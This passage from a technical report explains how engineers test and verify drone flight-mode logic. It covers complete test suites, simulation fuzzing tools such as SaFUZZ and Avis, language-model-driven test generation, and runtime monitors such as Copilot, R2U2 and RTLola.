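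The software may also have states that the model lacks, such as the variable that recorded a pilot takeover. The tester has to assume a limit, *k*, on the number of extra states. Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, write the resulting set of tests as

*T* = *C* · Σ^(≤*k*+1) · *W*

*C* contains one route to each state, Σ^(≤*k*+1) contains every sequence of up to *k* + 1 events, and the dots mean that the parts follow one another. If the software has at most *k* more states than the model and passes every test in *T*, it responds as the model does to every sequence of events, however long. A test suite with this property is called *complete*.

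For the invented drone, suppose the tests can read the name of the current state after every event. They then need no extra sequences to tell the model's six states apart, and the number of tests is at most 6 × 6^(*k*+1):

| Extra states allowed | Tests |
|---|---|
| 0 | 36 |
| 1 | 216 |
| 2 | 1,296 |
| 3 | 7,776 |
| 6 | 1,679,616 |

The first two figures, 36 and 216, equal the numbers of transitions and transition pairs. So if the software has no hidden states, and the tests check the state reached after each transition, covering all 36 transitions is enough. With one hidden state, covering all 216 pairs is enough if every test reaches a given state by the same route. Chow showed that pair coverage without this rule can miss a wrong transition. These counts also leave out the flight plan's own steps, such as the launch order. Including its four steps as events raises the first two figures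 to 60 and 600.

The limit on hidden states is hard to justify if nobody can see the code. Vaandrager and Melse (2024), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, point out that each added yes-or-no variable can double the number of states. For the drone, one such variable that mattered in every state would add six states and require about 1.7 million tests.

They also proved that the W-method has a wider guarantee than originally stated. It works for any software in which every state lies within *k* events of the routes in *C*, regardless of the number of states. With *k* = 1, the drone's 216 tests are complete for software with up to 42 states, provided each state lies within one event of a tested route. The tests could still miss an error that appears only after a longer sequence. Some newer methods that use fewer tests, including the H-method, do not always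 have this wider guarantee.

Chow tried the method by hand on three systems, with mixed results. A graphics command language with seven states needed about 400 tests, which exposed eight errors, but transition coverage would have found them all. A process-control module with five states and four inputs needed only 48 tests, which found a subtle error that both transition coverage and pair coverage could have missed. The third system, for telephone switching, needed 135 tests. Chow had checked only a few of them and found no errors.

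### Complete tests for control software

Chow assumed that the next state depends only on the present state and the event, with no timers, counters or other variables. The invented drone breaks this assumption, because "link lost" in HOLD has a different result after 20 seconds. At ten control cycles a second, a 20-second countdown would turn HOLD into 200 states that look alike from outside.

Peleska and Huang developed a way round this, and *Complete Agent-driven Model-based System Testing for Autonomous Systems* (Eder, Huang and Peleska, 2021) applies it to the controller of a driverless freight train. The method divides the possible inputs into classes according to which guards are true. Within a class, the exact speed or distance doesn't affect what the controller should do, so one example can stand for the whole class. On the drone, "link down for less than 20 seconds" and "link down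 for 20 seconds or more" would fall into different classes. The tests check only the response to the timer, so engineers have to test the timer itself separately.

The train controller has six states, like the drone, and 28 input classes. The H-method produced about 600 tests, none longer than four steps. Eder and colleagues also avoid guessing the number of hidden states, because developers of safety-critical software have the source code and can count the states by analysing it. The same analysis has to confirm that the code uses the model's guards. If the code uses 3 metres where the model has 0.3, testing one input from each class may not reveal the difference.

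Eder and colleagues argue that a complete test suite amounts to model checking of the code, which is already an accepted form of verification under DO-178C's supplement on formal methods. They name the control of thrust reversers, which help an aircraft brake after landing, as a suitable use in aviation. Like a drone's mode logic, this software takes continuous measurements as input but has only a few possible outputs.

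They recommend complete suites only for individual software modules. The tests take the shortest route to each state, so they often contain steps that no real journey would. In one example, the train goes from far away to almost at its destination in a single step, which is useful for checking how the controller handles a bad position reading. Airbus's verification experts similarly found tests generated from model coverage too fragmentary to demonstrate a complete function to regulators. Peleska keeps the shortest-route tests alongside realistic scenarios because unusual inputs often reveal faults.

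Two published tools for aircraft use the state machine less exhaustively. *CDST* (2020), a toolkit for testing cockpit displays, turns an aircraft's state machine into a tree of flight paths, repeating each loop at most once, and flies the paths in a simulator. *Automated System-level Testing of Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2024) describes a program that learns which paths through a drone's flight states make the system misbehave. The paper also examines how varied those paths are, because the program might keep triggering the same fault.

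### What full coverage leaves out

A forgotten transition does not lower the coverage figure. Tests can cover 100% of the requirements, the model and the code even though the invented drone has no event for a restored link. A complete test suite would not reveal the omission either, because it compares the software with a model that also lacks the event.

Tests can also miss timing errors. Suppose the tests apply "link lost" in HOLD after 5 seconds and after 30. They exercise both rows of the table but would still pass if the programmer had set the timer to 10 seconds instead of 20. They also don't include an intermittent link that keeps resetting the timer. In that case, the order of events may already have been tested, and only the intervals between them cause the problem.

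Full pair coverage tests events in succession, so it can miss all 342 cases in which events occur in the same control cycle. Engineers can include these cases by defining each input class as a combination of events. The drone would then have 64 classes and, assuming no hidden states, need at most 384 tests, which a computer could easily run. Allowing for one hidden state would raise the limit to 24,576 tests.

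Errors in what the software infers from its sensors are harder to include. Suppose the drone is in LAND, 60 metres up, and rain makes its lidar read 0.1 metres without reporting a fault, much as a misreading lidar caused two Amazon MK30s to stop their motors in the air. The landing guard receives these values:

| Situation | A: in LAND | B: low reading | C: no fault | Motors | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
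| Test 1, on the ground | true | true | true | stop | Yes |
| Rain, at 60 metres | true | true | true | stop | No |

The drone still falls even though the code passes all four MC/DC tests. In the rain, the guard receives the same inputs as in test 1, where stopping the motors is correct. Running all eight input combinations or using the W-method would not expose the error, because the code does what its specification requires. To expose it, a test has to include the drone's true height as well as the lidar reading, and its oracle has to use the true height.

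Hayhurst and colleagues describe code coverage as a check on tests that come from requirements, and write that "Coverage is a measure, not a method or a test". It was never supposed to prove an aircraft safe. If nobody wrote a requirement about rain, the fault lies in the requirements. A low figure is therefore more informative than a high one. A result of 35 transitions out of 36 identifies a cell that nobody has tested, but the table could still be wrong after all 36 have been covered.

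The reply is less convincing when a coverage figure decides when testing can stop. According to Peleska, aviation standards require tests to meet coverage and other completeness criteria but, unlike railway standards, do not require developers to investigate *test strength*, the ability of the tests to uncover faults. Engineers can measure it by planting errors in copies of the software and counting how many the tests catch. On the landing guard, the four MC/DC tests would catch a missing condition or an "or" in place of an "and", but could miss a wrong threshold. To represent the rain, engineers would have to plant an error in a simulated lidar rather than in the guard, whose code is correct.

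## Searching for edge cases in simulation and flight

Tests based on a transition table usually apply an event after the software has settled into a state. In flight, a pilot might take control two seconds into a takeoff, or a gust might push the drone across its geofence while the autopilot is changing modes. Engineers look for faults in these situations by *fuzzing*, which means running the program many times with automatically varied inputs and checking for bad results. Varying realistic events and their timing is more useful for testing mode logic than feeding the program corrupted data, as security researchers often do.

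### How to fuzz a state machine

Each test combines a state, an event, a delay and an environment. For the invented drone, a test might wait until the software enters CRUISE, wait 0.3 seconds more, then send "pilot takeover" in a strong wind. The drone has 36 pairs of state and event, so with 100 possible delays, three wind speeds and four levels of GPS quality, there are 43,200 possible tests. Running them all at one every 80 seconds would take 40 days, so a fuzzing tool runs only a sample.

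SaFUZZ, a tool that Chambers and colleagues built, ran 11,160 simulated tests in 248 hours, which is about that rate. They tested Drone Response, a search-and-rescue application that runs on top of the PX4 autopilot and that their research group had developed over eight years.

They began with hazard analysis. One researcher drew a tree of four kinds of failure: a transition that does not happen, a failsafe that does not start, a dangerous human action (such as taking over with the throttle in the wrong position), and features that work separately but interfere with each other. The team then wrote three test specifications, each listing the states, events, delays and conditions to combine:

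| Specification | Application states | Events | Tests | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human takeover | Takeoff, flying to a waypoint, hovering, landing, disarming | Switch to a manual mode; move the throttle | 3,600 | 10 |
| Failsafe commands | Flying to a waypoint, hovering | Hold, land or return | 6,480 | 56 |
| Geofence | Flying to a waypoint | Cross the boundary, then change mode | 1,080 | 11 |

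A specification also rules out certain pairs of states, such as the application hovering while the autopilot is in LAND. Each test needs a flight plan that takes the drone through the target state. The tool monitors the simulated flight, starts a timer when the target state first appears, and sends the event when the timer runs out. It then resets the simulator for the next test.

### Deciding whether a flight passed

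Many testing tools use a simple oracle that passes a drone if it completes its mission in time and stays close to its route. That oracle gives the wrong result when a pilot takes over, because it would pass a drone that ignores the pilot and finishes its delivery.

SaFUZZ uses a decision tree instead. For a takeover in CRUISE, a tree for the invented drone might look like this:

```
Did the takeover arrive while the drone was in CRUISE?
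  no  --> INVALID
  yes --> Did the drone enter HOLD within 1 second?
            no  --> FAIL
            yes --> Did it wait there for the pilot's instructions?
                      no  --> FAIL
                      yes --> PASS
```

The "invalid" result matters because a long delay can make the event arrive after the target state has ended. Such a run provides no evidence about that state, so counting it as a pass would make the software look better than it is.

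Someone has to know the correct answer to every question in the tree. Chambers and colleagues spent about six hours on the first version, using PX4's documentation and their own experience, and another hour or two on revisions. Even so, three of the 11 types of failure that SaFUZZ reported came from mistakes in the tree. On a multicopter, PX4 treats a command to loiter as a switch to POSCTL, since the aircraft hovers in both modes. The tree gave a loiter mode as the correct result, so SaFUZZ reported a failure when the aircraft didn't enter one.

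Those mistakes took up some of the engineers' time, but the opposite mistake, passing a faulty run, would be worse. If the people who wrote the tree had believed that a drone should ignore its pilot during takeoff, SaFUZZ would have passed every run in which the drone did so.

PGFUZZ, by Kim, Ozmen and colleagues, takes its oracle from written policies about how a vehicle should behave. Experts have to express these policies in temporal logic, the notation that model checkers use for properties. This makes the oracle precise, but someone still has to know what the vehicle should do.

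### From failed runs to faults

Only 77 of the 11,160 runs failed, and many of those had the same cause. To avoid studying every one, SaFUZZ turns each failed run into a list of numbers *x* and divides the runs into clusters that make the following sum small:

Σ ‖*x* − *μ*‖²

Here *μ* is the average of the run's own cluster, and ‖*x* − *μ*‖ is the run's distance from it. The tool selects the runs nearest to and furthest from the average in each cluster. The nearest run is typical of its cluster, while the furthest may show a different fault. The tool could still miss a rare fault between these two.

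SaFUZZ then runs more tests around each selected run and works out the smallest combination of conditions that is enough to cause the failure. It draws the result as a *fault tree*, a diagram that connects a failure to its causes. The paper's first author and the lead architect of Drone Response compared each tree with the flight logs. Seven of the 11 types were real faults in modes or states, and one was a fault in PX4 itself. The team tried to reproduce six of these eight on a real six-rotor drone:

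| Fault in simulation | Real drone |
|---|---|
| Ignored a command to land while hovering | Recurred: it began to land, then flew to the next waypoint |
| Ignored a human takeover during takeoff | Recurred |
| Switched back and forth between OFFBOARD and LAND | Recurred: it nearly crashed |
| Ignored a command to return during takeoff | Recurred |
| After a geofence breach, ignored a takeover until it had returned and landed | Did not recur |
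| Ignored a takeover after a geofence warning | Did not recur |
| Switched between landing and takeoff because of GPS noise | Not tried: GPS conditions are hard to control |
| PX4 did not disarm after landing in a manual mode | Not tried: it might have caused a crash |

The drone ignored the return command because the requirements didn't specify what "return" should mean during takeoff. The team decided that the drone should land in that case.

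To find out whether ordinary testing would have caught these faults, the researchers ran SaFUZZ on a copy of the software from January 2024 and then checked what the developers had fixed since. The developers had found only one, the ignored command to land, which they fixed in July 2024. The paper gives the comparison period once as January to July 2024 and elsewhere as 18 months ending in July 2025. The later date must be right, because the researchers examined code changes up to 16 July 2025.

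In those 18 months, the developers ran thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of real flights, so the faults were not easy to find by ordinary means. But SaFUZZ had the advantage of being aimed at mode changes by people who knew the system well. The researchers studied only one system and did not run a competing tool on it, so it is unclear how much of the success came from SaFUZZ and how much from those people's knowledge.

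### The takeover that worked only after a few seconds

In one of the seven faults, the pilot switched to POSCTL, the mode in which a person flies with the control sticks, while the drone was taking off. SaFUZZ ran this test 20 times for each range of delays:

| Delay | Runs in which the takeover failed |
|---|---|
| 0.05 to 1 second | 100% |
| 1 to 5 seconds | 65% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 0% |

During the application's single TAKEOFF state, the autopilot starts in STABILIZED mode, which keeps the aircraft level without holding its position, and later changes to OFFBOARD. The takeover failed whenever it arrived during STABILIZED and worked whenever it arrived during OFFBOARD, so the delay mattered only because it determined which mode the autopilot was in.

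If the delays in the middle row were spread evenly, the change to OFFBOARD came after about

1 + 0.65 × 4 = 3.6 seconds

Before then, a pilot who saw the drone rising towards a branch could not have stopped it by switching to POSCTL. Chambers and colleagues had worked on the system for years without knowing this.

A transition table for the application would not reveal the fault, because it has only one row for a takeover during TAKEOFF. A test that sent the command after six seconds would pass and cover that row. The range of delays also matters. The paper's example specification stops at 1.2 seconds, but the reported results go up to 10. With only the shorter delays, the takeover would have failed almost every time, and the researchers would not have seen that it starts working later. Dividing TAKEOFF into two states, one for each autopilot mode, would make the difference visible to designers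 and testers.

### Commands that undo each other

Another fault appeared when someone selected OFFBOARD while the drone was landing after a geofence breach. The drone switched back and forth between OFFBOARD and LAND. Each time OFFBOARD became active, the drone steered towards an old target, which made it jerk. On the real aircraft, this nearly caused a crash, and the test pilot had to take manual control.

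Landing after a breach and obeying a command to resume the mission are both reasonable, so the specification needs a rule for when both apply. For example, LAND could block OFFBOARD until the drone is back inside its boundary, and the application could discard its old target before taking control again.

*Mission (Im)Possible* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar loop in PX4. When a drone enters a no-fly zone, PX4 tries to push it back out. In a narrow corridor between two no-fly zones, this can push the drone into the other zone, and PX4 then pushes it back the other way. This can repeat until a person intervenes.

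They also found a timing fault that makes PX4 report the wrong behaviour to the operator. When the operator pauses a mission, one part of the software changes the mode to Hold while another may still be using the next waypoint as its target. If so, the screen shows "Hold" while the drone keeps flying. An oracle that checked only the mode would pass this run, so the oracle must also check whether the drone stops.

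### People at the controls

Two years before SaFUZZ, members of the same group built a tool to study human mistakes. In *HIFuzz*, Chambers, Vierhauser and colleagues (2023) describe three levels of testing. At the first level, a program takes the pilot's place, so the computer can run many tests with few resources. At the second, a person uses a real handheld controller to fly a simulated drone. At the third, testing moves to real aircraft after a safety review.

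The researchers ran 700 tests at the first level, out of about 160,000 possible combinations, and repeated 29 of them with people. Four reviewers judged 19 of the 29 problematic, but had disagreed about 12 before discussing them. If people who built the system disagree about what counts as a failure, a decision tree cannot settle the question by itself, because it applies whichever answer the people who wrote it chose.

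In three of the tests, the pilot used the switch that is supposed to stop the motors, and the simulated drone responded differently each time. It landed immediately in one test and flew back to its launch point in another. In the third, the pilot and the onboard software fought for control until the drone crashed. The researchers compare this "tug-of-war" to the Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian Airlines 302 crashes, in which software repeatedly pushed an airliner's nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

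Other problems came from what pilots had to do. PX4 required the throttle to be fully down before the motors could start, but a pilot who took over in flight needed it in the middle, or the drone would drop. Pilots therefore had to move the throttle during takeoff, sometimes while supervising several drones. They usually remembered, but often left it slightly off centre. In spring 2023, this contributed to an incident in which a drone crossed a geofence and climbed to 734 feet, above the legal limit of 400.

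The pilots said they had put the throttle in the wrong place because of stress and workload, an explanation that a simulated pilot making the same mistake could not give. The team therefore decided that a reminder would not be enough, and changed the software so that the drone could take off with the throttle already in the middle.

### Sensor failures around mode changes

An autopilot reads its sensors thousands of times a second, and any sensor can fail at any reading. Taylor, Chen and colleagues (2021) calculate in *Avis* that a drone with seven sensors and no spares has more than 100,000 possible combinations of failure and timing in each second of flight.

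Random testing can easily miss a fault that appears only briefly. If a failure is dangerous during a fraction *f* of the flight, the chance that *n* random tests all miss that period is

(1 − *f*)ⁿ

For a window of half a second in an 80-second flight, *f* is 1/160, so 100 random tests have a 53% chance of missing it. That chance is higher if the tests must also pick the right sensor to fail.

Taylor and colleagues built a tool, also called Avis, that runs a normal simulated flight and records when the mode changes. It then repeats the flight with sensors failing at those moments, and later at other moments. The idea is that programmers often write failure handling for one mode and overlook what happens near the boundary with the next. The tool also skips tests that are likely to repeat one another. For example, if a drone has two spare compasses, the tool treats the failure of either one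 as the same test.

They compared Avis with other methods on PX4 and ArduPilot, giving each method two hours per flight plan:

| Method | Unsafe runs found |
|---|---|
| Avis | 165 |
| Machine-learning predictions, with Avis's search order | 70 |
| Random choice | 5 |
| Machine-learning predictions, with the standard search order | 2 |

The 165 runs came from 10 previously unknown faults. The autopilots' developers had confirmed two of these faults by publication. The second and fourth rows use the same prediction method, so much of the difference was due to the search order.

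One fault in ArduPilot occurs when the accelerometer fails less than 2 metres above the ground during a landing. The failsafe then abandons the landing and tries to fly home, using GPS to judge height. GPS is accurate enough for this at normal flying heights but not so close to the ground, so the drone crashes. Finishing the landing would have been safer. Avis found the fault in an hour, whereas random testing would have needed nearly 10 hours for a 98% chance of triggering it.

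Avis's oracle looks for crashes and for flights that differ too much from normal ones. It compares two flights at the same moment by calculating

*d* = √(*p*² + *a*² + *m*²)

where *p* and *a* are the scaled differences in position and acceleration, and *m* is the number of mode changes that separate the two modes. A flight fails if its distance from every normal flight is greater than the largest distance between any two normal flights. Nobody has to write down the correct response to each failure, although developers do have to name the modes, such as returning home, in which a departure from the plan is acceptable. But this oracle would miss the ignored takeover, because a drone that ignores its pilot flies just like a normal one.

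Avis also injects only faults in which a sensor stops working and reports that it has failed. It would not reproduce the December 2024 crashes of Amazon's delivery drones, in which a lidar kept working but gave false heights in the rain. To search for such faults, the tool would have to inject plausible but wrong readings.

### Tests written by language models

Testers spend much of their time inventing scenarios, setting up simulators and reading logs. *LLM-Agents Driven Automated Simulation Testing and Analysis of small Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (Duvvuru, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoSimTest, which uses language models for this work. One model writes a scenario based on records of about 200 past incidents, and a person checks it. Other models then write the flight plan, configure the simulator and analyse the flight log.

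All 25 sets of scripts that AutoSimTest produced passed an automatic check of their format and limits. The system also identified the problem in all seven logs from flights in which the researchers had made a sensor fail. Because every log contained a failure, this result does not show how often the system would raise a false alarm. Some scenarios were too detailed for the simulator, which could not reproduce the movements of a drowning person in a river. The evaluation showed that language models could produce usable tests, but it reported no new faults in the autopilots.

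Liang and colleagues' system, published in October 2026, found new faults in the PX4 and ArduPilot autopilots. One language model reads selected parts of the autopilot's code and suggests possible faults. A second writes a test for each and runs it in a simulator, and a third checks the log to see whether the predicted fault occurred. The first model suggested 428 possible faults. The researchers set aside 235 that needed special hardware, such as a camera mount, and tested the other 193. The system reported 147 of these as real. Human experts rejected 40 and, after removing duplicates, confirmed 105 faults.

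In more than half of the 105, the software handled inputs badly, for example by accepting a geofence with a negative radius. Another 29 arose because different parts of the software held conflicting information, as with the pause command that changed the mode without stopping the drone. In eight cases, a safeguard did not work properly. For example, PX4 could return a drone to a home position inside a no-fly zone.

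This approach needs no general oracle, because each suggested fault comes with its own prediction of what should appear in the log. In a separate trial on 50 logs, half of them containing a real fault, the log-reading model missed six faults and raised three false alarms. Without the prediction, it missed seven and raised 11 false alarms. Because the model can miss real faults, some of the 46 suggestions it rejected in the main study may have been real. People still need to check the results, as the 40 false reports show. Some treated a valid special value as an error, and others combined conditions that could never occur together.

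### When simulation and flight disagree

The two SaFUZZ faults that did not recur on the real drone both involved geofences. Chambers and colleagues conclude that the simulator represented geofences poorly. In flight, the drone often reacted to a boundary earlier than they expected, and its reaction varied. This also weakens the evidence from the geofence tests that passed, because a simulator that produces failures not seen in flight can also miss failures that would happen there.

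Imprecise timing in the real tests is another possible explanation. In simulation, SaFUZZ controlled the delay to a fraction of a second. In the field, one person watched a screen and told the pilot when the drone had reached the right state, and the pilot then moved a switch, so the delay depended on how quickly two people reacted. A single flight without a failure is also weak evidence against an intermittent fault. At the middle range of delays, even the takeover fault would not appear in about one run in three.

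Some faults appear only in real flight. For several months, a fault affected about one in seven of the HIFuzz team's real takeoffs but never occurred in the simulator. The team warns that this is a particular risk with race conditions, in which the result depends on which of two parts of the software acts first. A simulator may run those parts with different timing from the aircraft's computers. *aerial-autonomy-stack* (2026), which presents a system that runs the same software in simulation and on real drones, similarly argues that engineers underestimate problems at the connections between software and hardware. Better models of wind and drag would not remove these problems.

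Engineers can also start from real flights. *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025) describes Surrealist, a tool that recreates a real test flight in simulation and then generates harder versions of it. If the recreated flight does not match the original, engineers know that the simulator is wrong before they rely on the new tests. *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026) aims to save simulation time when searching for obstacle layouts that bring a drone too close to a collision. It trains a neural network on earlier simulations to predict which layouts are worth trying, but the network also learns any errors in the simulator.

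Real flights are too slow and risky to replace simulation, but a few can be enough to check a repair. If an unrepaired fault affects one takeoff in seven, the chance of seeing no failure in two takeoffs is (6/7)² = 73%. Over 20 takeoffs, that chance falls below 5%, provided that the takeoffs are independent and the conditions resemble those in which the fault first appeared.

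## Monitoring mode changes during flight

Engineers cannot simulate every combination of weather, timing and sensor errors that a real delivery might encounter. A *runtime monitor* checks a stated property during the delivery, using data from the aircraft such as its current state and sensor readings, and raises an alarm if the data violate the property. Engineers decide separately how the aircraft should respond to an alarm.

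Model checking covers every behaviour of a model, and testing covers the runs that engineers choose. A monitor checks only the current flight, but it checks the real aircraft in real weather. It also has far less to check. The invented drone's largest model had about 391 million combinations, while a 20-minute flight sampled ten times a second produces 12,000 samples, which the monitor handles one at a time. However, a monitor finds a fault only when the fault occurs in the air, and a flight without alarms is weak evidence that the next one will be free of faults.

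Not every property suits a monitor. A monitor can never report that the drone has broken a liveness property, such as eventually coming down after losing its link. If the requirement sets a 30-minute deadline, the monitor can report a violation if the drone is still in the air when the time is up. Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, point out that researchers use several competing definitions of what a monitor can check.

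### A monitor for entering automatic flight

Suppose the invented drone must enter automatic flight only if its position has been valid for the last two seconds. Let "auto" be true when the drone is in CRUISE, and "valid" be true when the autopilot reports a usable position estimate. Past-time temporal logic can express this rule, because its operators look back from the present sample:

| Formula | Meaning |
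|---|---|
| Y *p* | *p* was true at the previous sample |
| H₂₀ *p* | *p* is true now and was true at each of the previous 20 samples |
| O₂₀ *p* | *p* is true now or was true at one or more of the previous 20 samples |
| *p* S *q* | *q* was true at some sample, and *p* has been true at every sample since |

The letters stand for "yesterday", "historically", "once" and "since". "Since" can describe a latch. For example, (¬reset) S low is true from the moment the battery runs low until someone resets the warning.

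At ten samples a second, the rule for the drone is

(auto ∧ ¬Y auto) ⇒ H₂₀ valid

The left side is true only at the sample where the drone enters CRUISE. The right side covers 21 samples, because two seconds contain 20 intervals and both endpoints are included.

A program can check the formula by counting valid samples in a row:

```
at the start:
    count = 0
    was_auto = false

at every sample:
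    if valid:  count = the smaller of (count + 1) and 21
    otherwise: count = 0
    if auto and not was_auto and count < 21:  raise the alarm
    was_auto = auto
```

To keep the next table short, it has two samples a second, so the count must reach 5.

| Time (s) | Position valid | State | Count | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | yes | TAKEOFF | 1 | |
| 0.5 | yes | TAKEOFF | 2 | |
| 1.0 | no | TAKEOFF | 0 | |
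| 1.5 | yes | TAKEOFF | 1 | |
| 2.0 | yes | TAKEOFF | 2 | |
| 2.5 | yes | CRUISE | 3 | yes |
| 3.0 | yes | CRUISE | 4 | |
| 3.5 | yes | HOLD | 5 | |
| 4.0 | yes | CRUISE | 5 | |

The drone enters CRUISE at 2.5 seconds, when its position has been valid for only one second, so the monitor raises the alarm. A brief link failure then sends the drone to HOLD. When it re-enters CRUISE at 4 seconds, its position has been valid for long enough.

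The monitor needs little memory. At ten samples a second, a program that stored every reading in the formula would keep the previous 20 values of "valid" and the previous value of "auto", or 21 bits. The algorithm above needs 6 bits: 5 for the count, which has 22 possible values, and 1 for the previous value of "auto". At 100 samples a second, the figures would be 201 bits and 9 bits. Neither version needs more memory for a longer flight.

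### Copilot and the Langley drones

NASA writes monitors like this in a language called Copilot, which *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes. A Copilot program consists of *streams*, which are sequences with one value per time step. External streams bring in data from the aircraft, and equations compute further streams from them. A *trigger* makes the monitor call a function that the developers write whenever a particular true-or-false stream is true. For the invented drone, "valid" and "auto" would be external streams, the count a computed stream, and the alarm a trigger.

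Copilot's compiler turns the program into C code. It first rejects any stream that depends on future values or needs an unlimited history, so it can set the amount of memory before the flight. Each computed stream gets a *ring buffer*, a fixed-length array in which the newest value overwrites the oldest. Copilot's standard example is a thermostat that averages the last five temperatures, so its buffer holds five numbers. The C code has no loops or recursion, which helps limit the time each step takes.

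The developer must also choose the buffer's initial values. The thermostat starts with five placeholder readings of 19.5 degrees. For the drone's monitor, a starting count of 0 is the safe choice. If the count started at 21 and the monitor restarted in mid-air, the drone could enter CRUISE at the first valid reading.

Engineers can generate Copilot monitors from requirements written in restricted English with NASA's FRET tool, instead of writing the streams by hand. *Monitoring ROS2* (Perez, Mavridou and colleagues, 2022) describes this approach for robots, and *Monitoring ICAROUS* describes it for the NASA drone software in which Humphrey and Muñoz found a chain of faults.

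The monitor in the table raises its alarm as the drone enters CRUISE, which is too late to prevent the change. Scott and colleagues worked with a team at NASA's Langley Research Center on a monitoring application that ran on experimental drones and read data that other parts of the flight software published. It warned of potentially dangerous mode changes before they happened, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. The invented drone's monitor could similarly evaluate H₂₀ valid throughout TAKEOFF and show "not ready for CRUISE" until it became true.

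Before the flights, the team gathered three kinds of evidence that the monitors were safe to carry:

1. a proof that the C code matched the Copilot program
2. randomised tests and memory measurements, to show that the monitors used limited time and memory
3. randomised tests for crashes and exceptions.

All this evidence concerns the monitors' code and its effect on the rest of the aircraft. It does not show that the warnings were useful, and Scott and colleagues give no figures for correct or false warnings in flight.

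### Proving that the monitor's code is right

A faulty monitor can be worse than none, because a false alarm may end a safe flight and a crash in the monitor may disturb other software. CopilotVerifier, a tool that runs alongside Copilot's compiler, produced the proof for the Langley monitors. It uses *translation validation*, which checks each C program the compiler produces instead of proving that the compiler is always right. Engineers therefore have to run it again whenever they change a monitor.

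The tool treats the Copilot program and the C program as two state machines that take one step per sample. It then proves that

- both start with matching values
- if their values match before a step, they match after it, whatever the inputs
- in every step, both call the same trigger functions with the same data.

Together, these facts mean that the programs behave alike on a flight of any length. For the invented drone, the tool would assume that the count in the Copilot program equals the count in the C program, whatever that count is. It would then use a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a logical formula, to look for a case in which the next counts differ. If no such case exists, that part of the proof is complete. The thermostat needs five proofs of this kind for its starting values and 44 for the step. Thirty of the 44 confirm that the program never reads or writes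 outside its buffer.

The team tried the tool on Copilot's own test examples and found errors in the compiler. Scott and colleagues cite eight bug reports, which cover unsafe use of memory, incorrect C code, and differences in meaning between Copilot and C. In one case, a function that returns the sign of a number gave 0 for zero in Copilot but 1 in the C code. A monitor that applied this function to vertical speed could have treated a hovering drone as climbing. Copilot's developers have fixed all eight bugs.

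The project took just under a year, and the tool has 1,854 lines of code, plus 871 added to an existing Copilot library. Proving a whole compiler correct has tended to take several people several years. The saving comes partly from relying on existing software, and some of that software remains unproved:

- Clang, the compiler that translates the C code into the intermediate form that the tool analyses
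- Crucible, the library that models what this intermediate form does
- Copilot's translation of its own streams into logic, which the team has checked mainly by careful engineering and comparison with Copilot's interpreter
- the trigger functions, which must not overwrite the monitor's memory.

The tool analyses unoptimised code because Clang's optimisation can change the program's structure so much that the tool no longer recognises it. Developers may turn optimisation on for the version that flies, but they then rely on Clang to preserve the program's behaviour.

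CopilotVerifier checks decimal arithmetic less strictly than the rest of the program. By default, it confirms that both programs apply the same operations to the same numbers in the same order, but not that the results are accurate. This was enough to check a monitor that tracks separation from other aircraft, and the solver finished the main proof in less than a second. Sometimes the tool fails to verify a correct program, and the developer has to rewrite it or state an extra assumption. For example, adding 1 to the largest possible integer has no defined result in C, so a developer may state that a sensor reading never gets that high. CopilotVerifier accepts this assumption without proof, so the flight software has to ensure it holds.

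### R2U2 and RTLola

R2U2, developed largely at Iowa State University, and RTLola, developed at the CISPA research centre in Germany, are other monitoring systems that have been used on aircraft. They differ most in how engineers write the properties to check.

| | R2U2 | RTLola |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Temporal logic with time limits | Equations over streams, like Copilot's |
| Well suited to | The order and timing of events | Averages, counts and comparisons between sensors |
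| A new property | Becomes instructions for an unchanged program | Runs in an interpreter or becomes a new program or circuit |
| Hardware | Ordinary computers, small microcontrollers, FPGAs | Ordinary computers, FPGAs |
| Aircraft | NASA's Swift and DragonEye drones | DLR's superARTIS helicopter, Volocopter's VoloDrone |

A monitor can run on its own FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure. Because the monitor shares no processor time or memory with the flight software, it cannot slow that software down.

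*R2U2 Playground* (Aurandt, Rozier and Jones, 2025) describes stream languages as arguably more expressive than temporal logic but harder to learn, because each tool has its own language. The drone's rule is easy to write in either, but a stream language is better suited to a rule that compares GPS speed with its average over the last two minutes.

R2U2's latest version is written in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. Aurandt, Jones and Rozier, in *Towards a Safe, Verified Runtime Monitor for Embedded Systems*, ran it on a 48 MHz microcontroller with 48 kilobytes of working memory and no operating system. A set of 35 past-time formulas took 8 milliseconds on average. That would fit easily within the 100 milliseconds available at ten samples a second, but would barely fit at 100 samples a second and would be too slow at 200. R2U2 saves memory by storing a run of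 identical results as a single entry, much as the drone's counter does.

While writing proofs by hand for R2U2's operators, Aurandt and colleagues found several errors in earlier versions. For example, a queue with one slot always appeared empty, which had gone unnoticed because the old software gave every queue two spare slots. They then used the verifier Verus to check the Rust code of 25 operators. Engineers using Copilot have to repeat such proofs for each new property, but R2U2 runs every property on the same program, so its proofs don't have to be repeated. However, Verus could not check all of the code, and the proofs do not cover the compiler that turns formulas into R2U2's instructions.

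Before the flight, RTLola can calculate how much memory the monitor will need. *A Tutorial on Stream-based Monitoring* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2025) gives the rule for a basic version of the language: if the equations look back at most *k* steps in a stream, the monitor must keep that stream's previous *k* values. The drone's monitor looks back one step in both the count and "auto", so it keeps two earlier values, one from each. A stream may depend on its own past value, as the count does, but RTLola rejects a stream that depends on its own present value, because that value would be needed to calculate itself. For an older version of the language, *Verified Rust Monitors for Lola Specifications* (2020) presents a compiler that produces Rust programs that can each be proved correct individually, though Aurandt and colleagues consider that burdensome.

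*RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2020) describes FPGA monitors built for superARTIS, a large uncrewed helicopter that the German Aerospace Center (DLR) uses for research. The three specifications covered the geofence, the validity of sensor readings, and agreement between sensors. Each needed less than 600 bytes of memory and at most about 2.1 watts.

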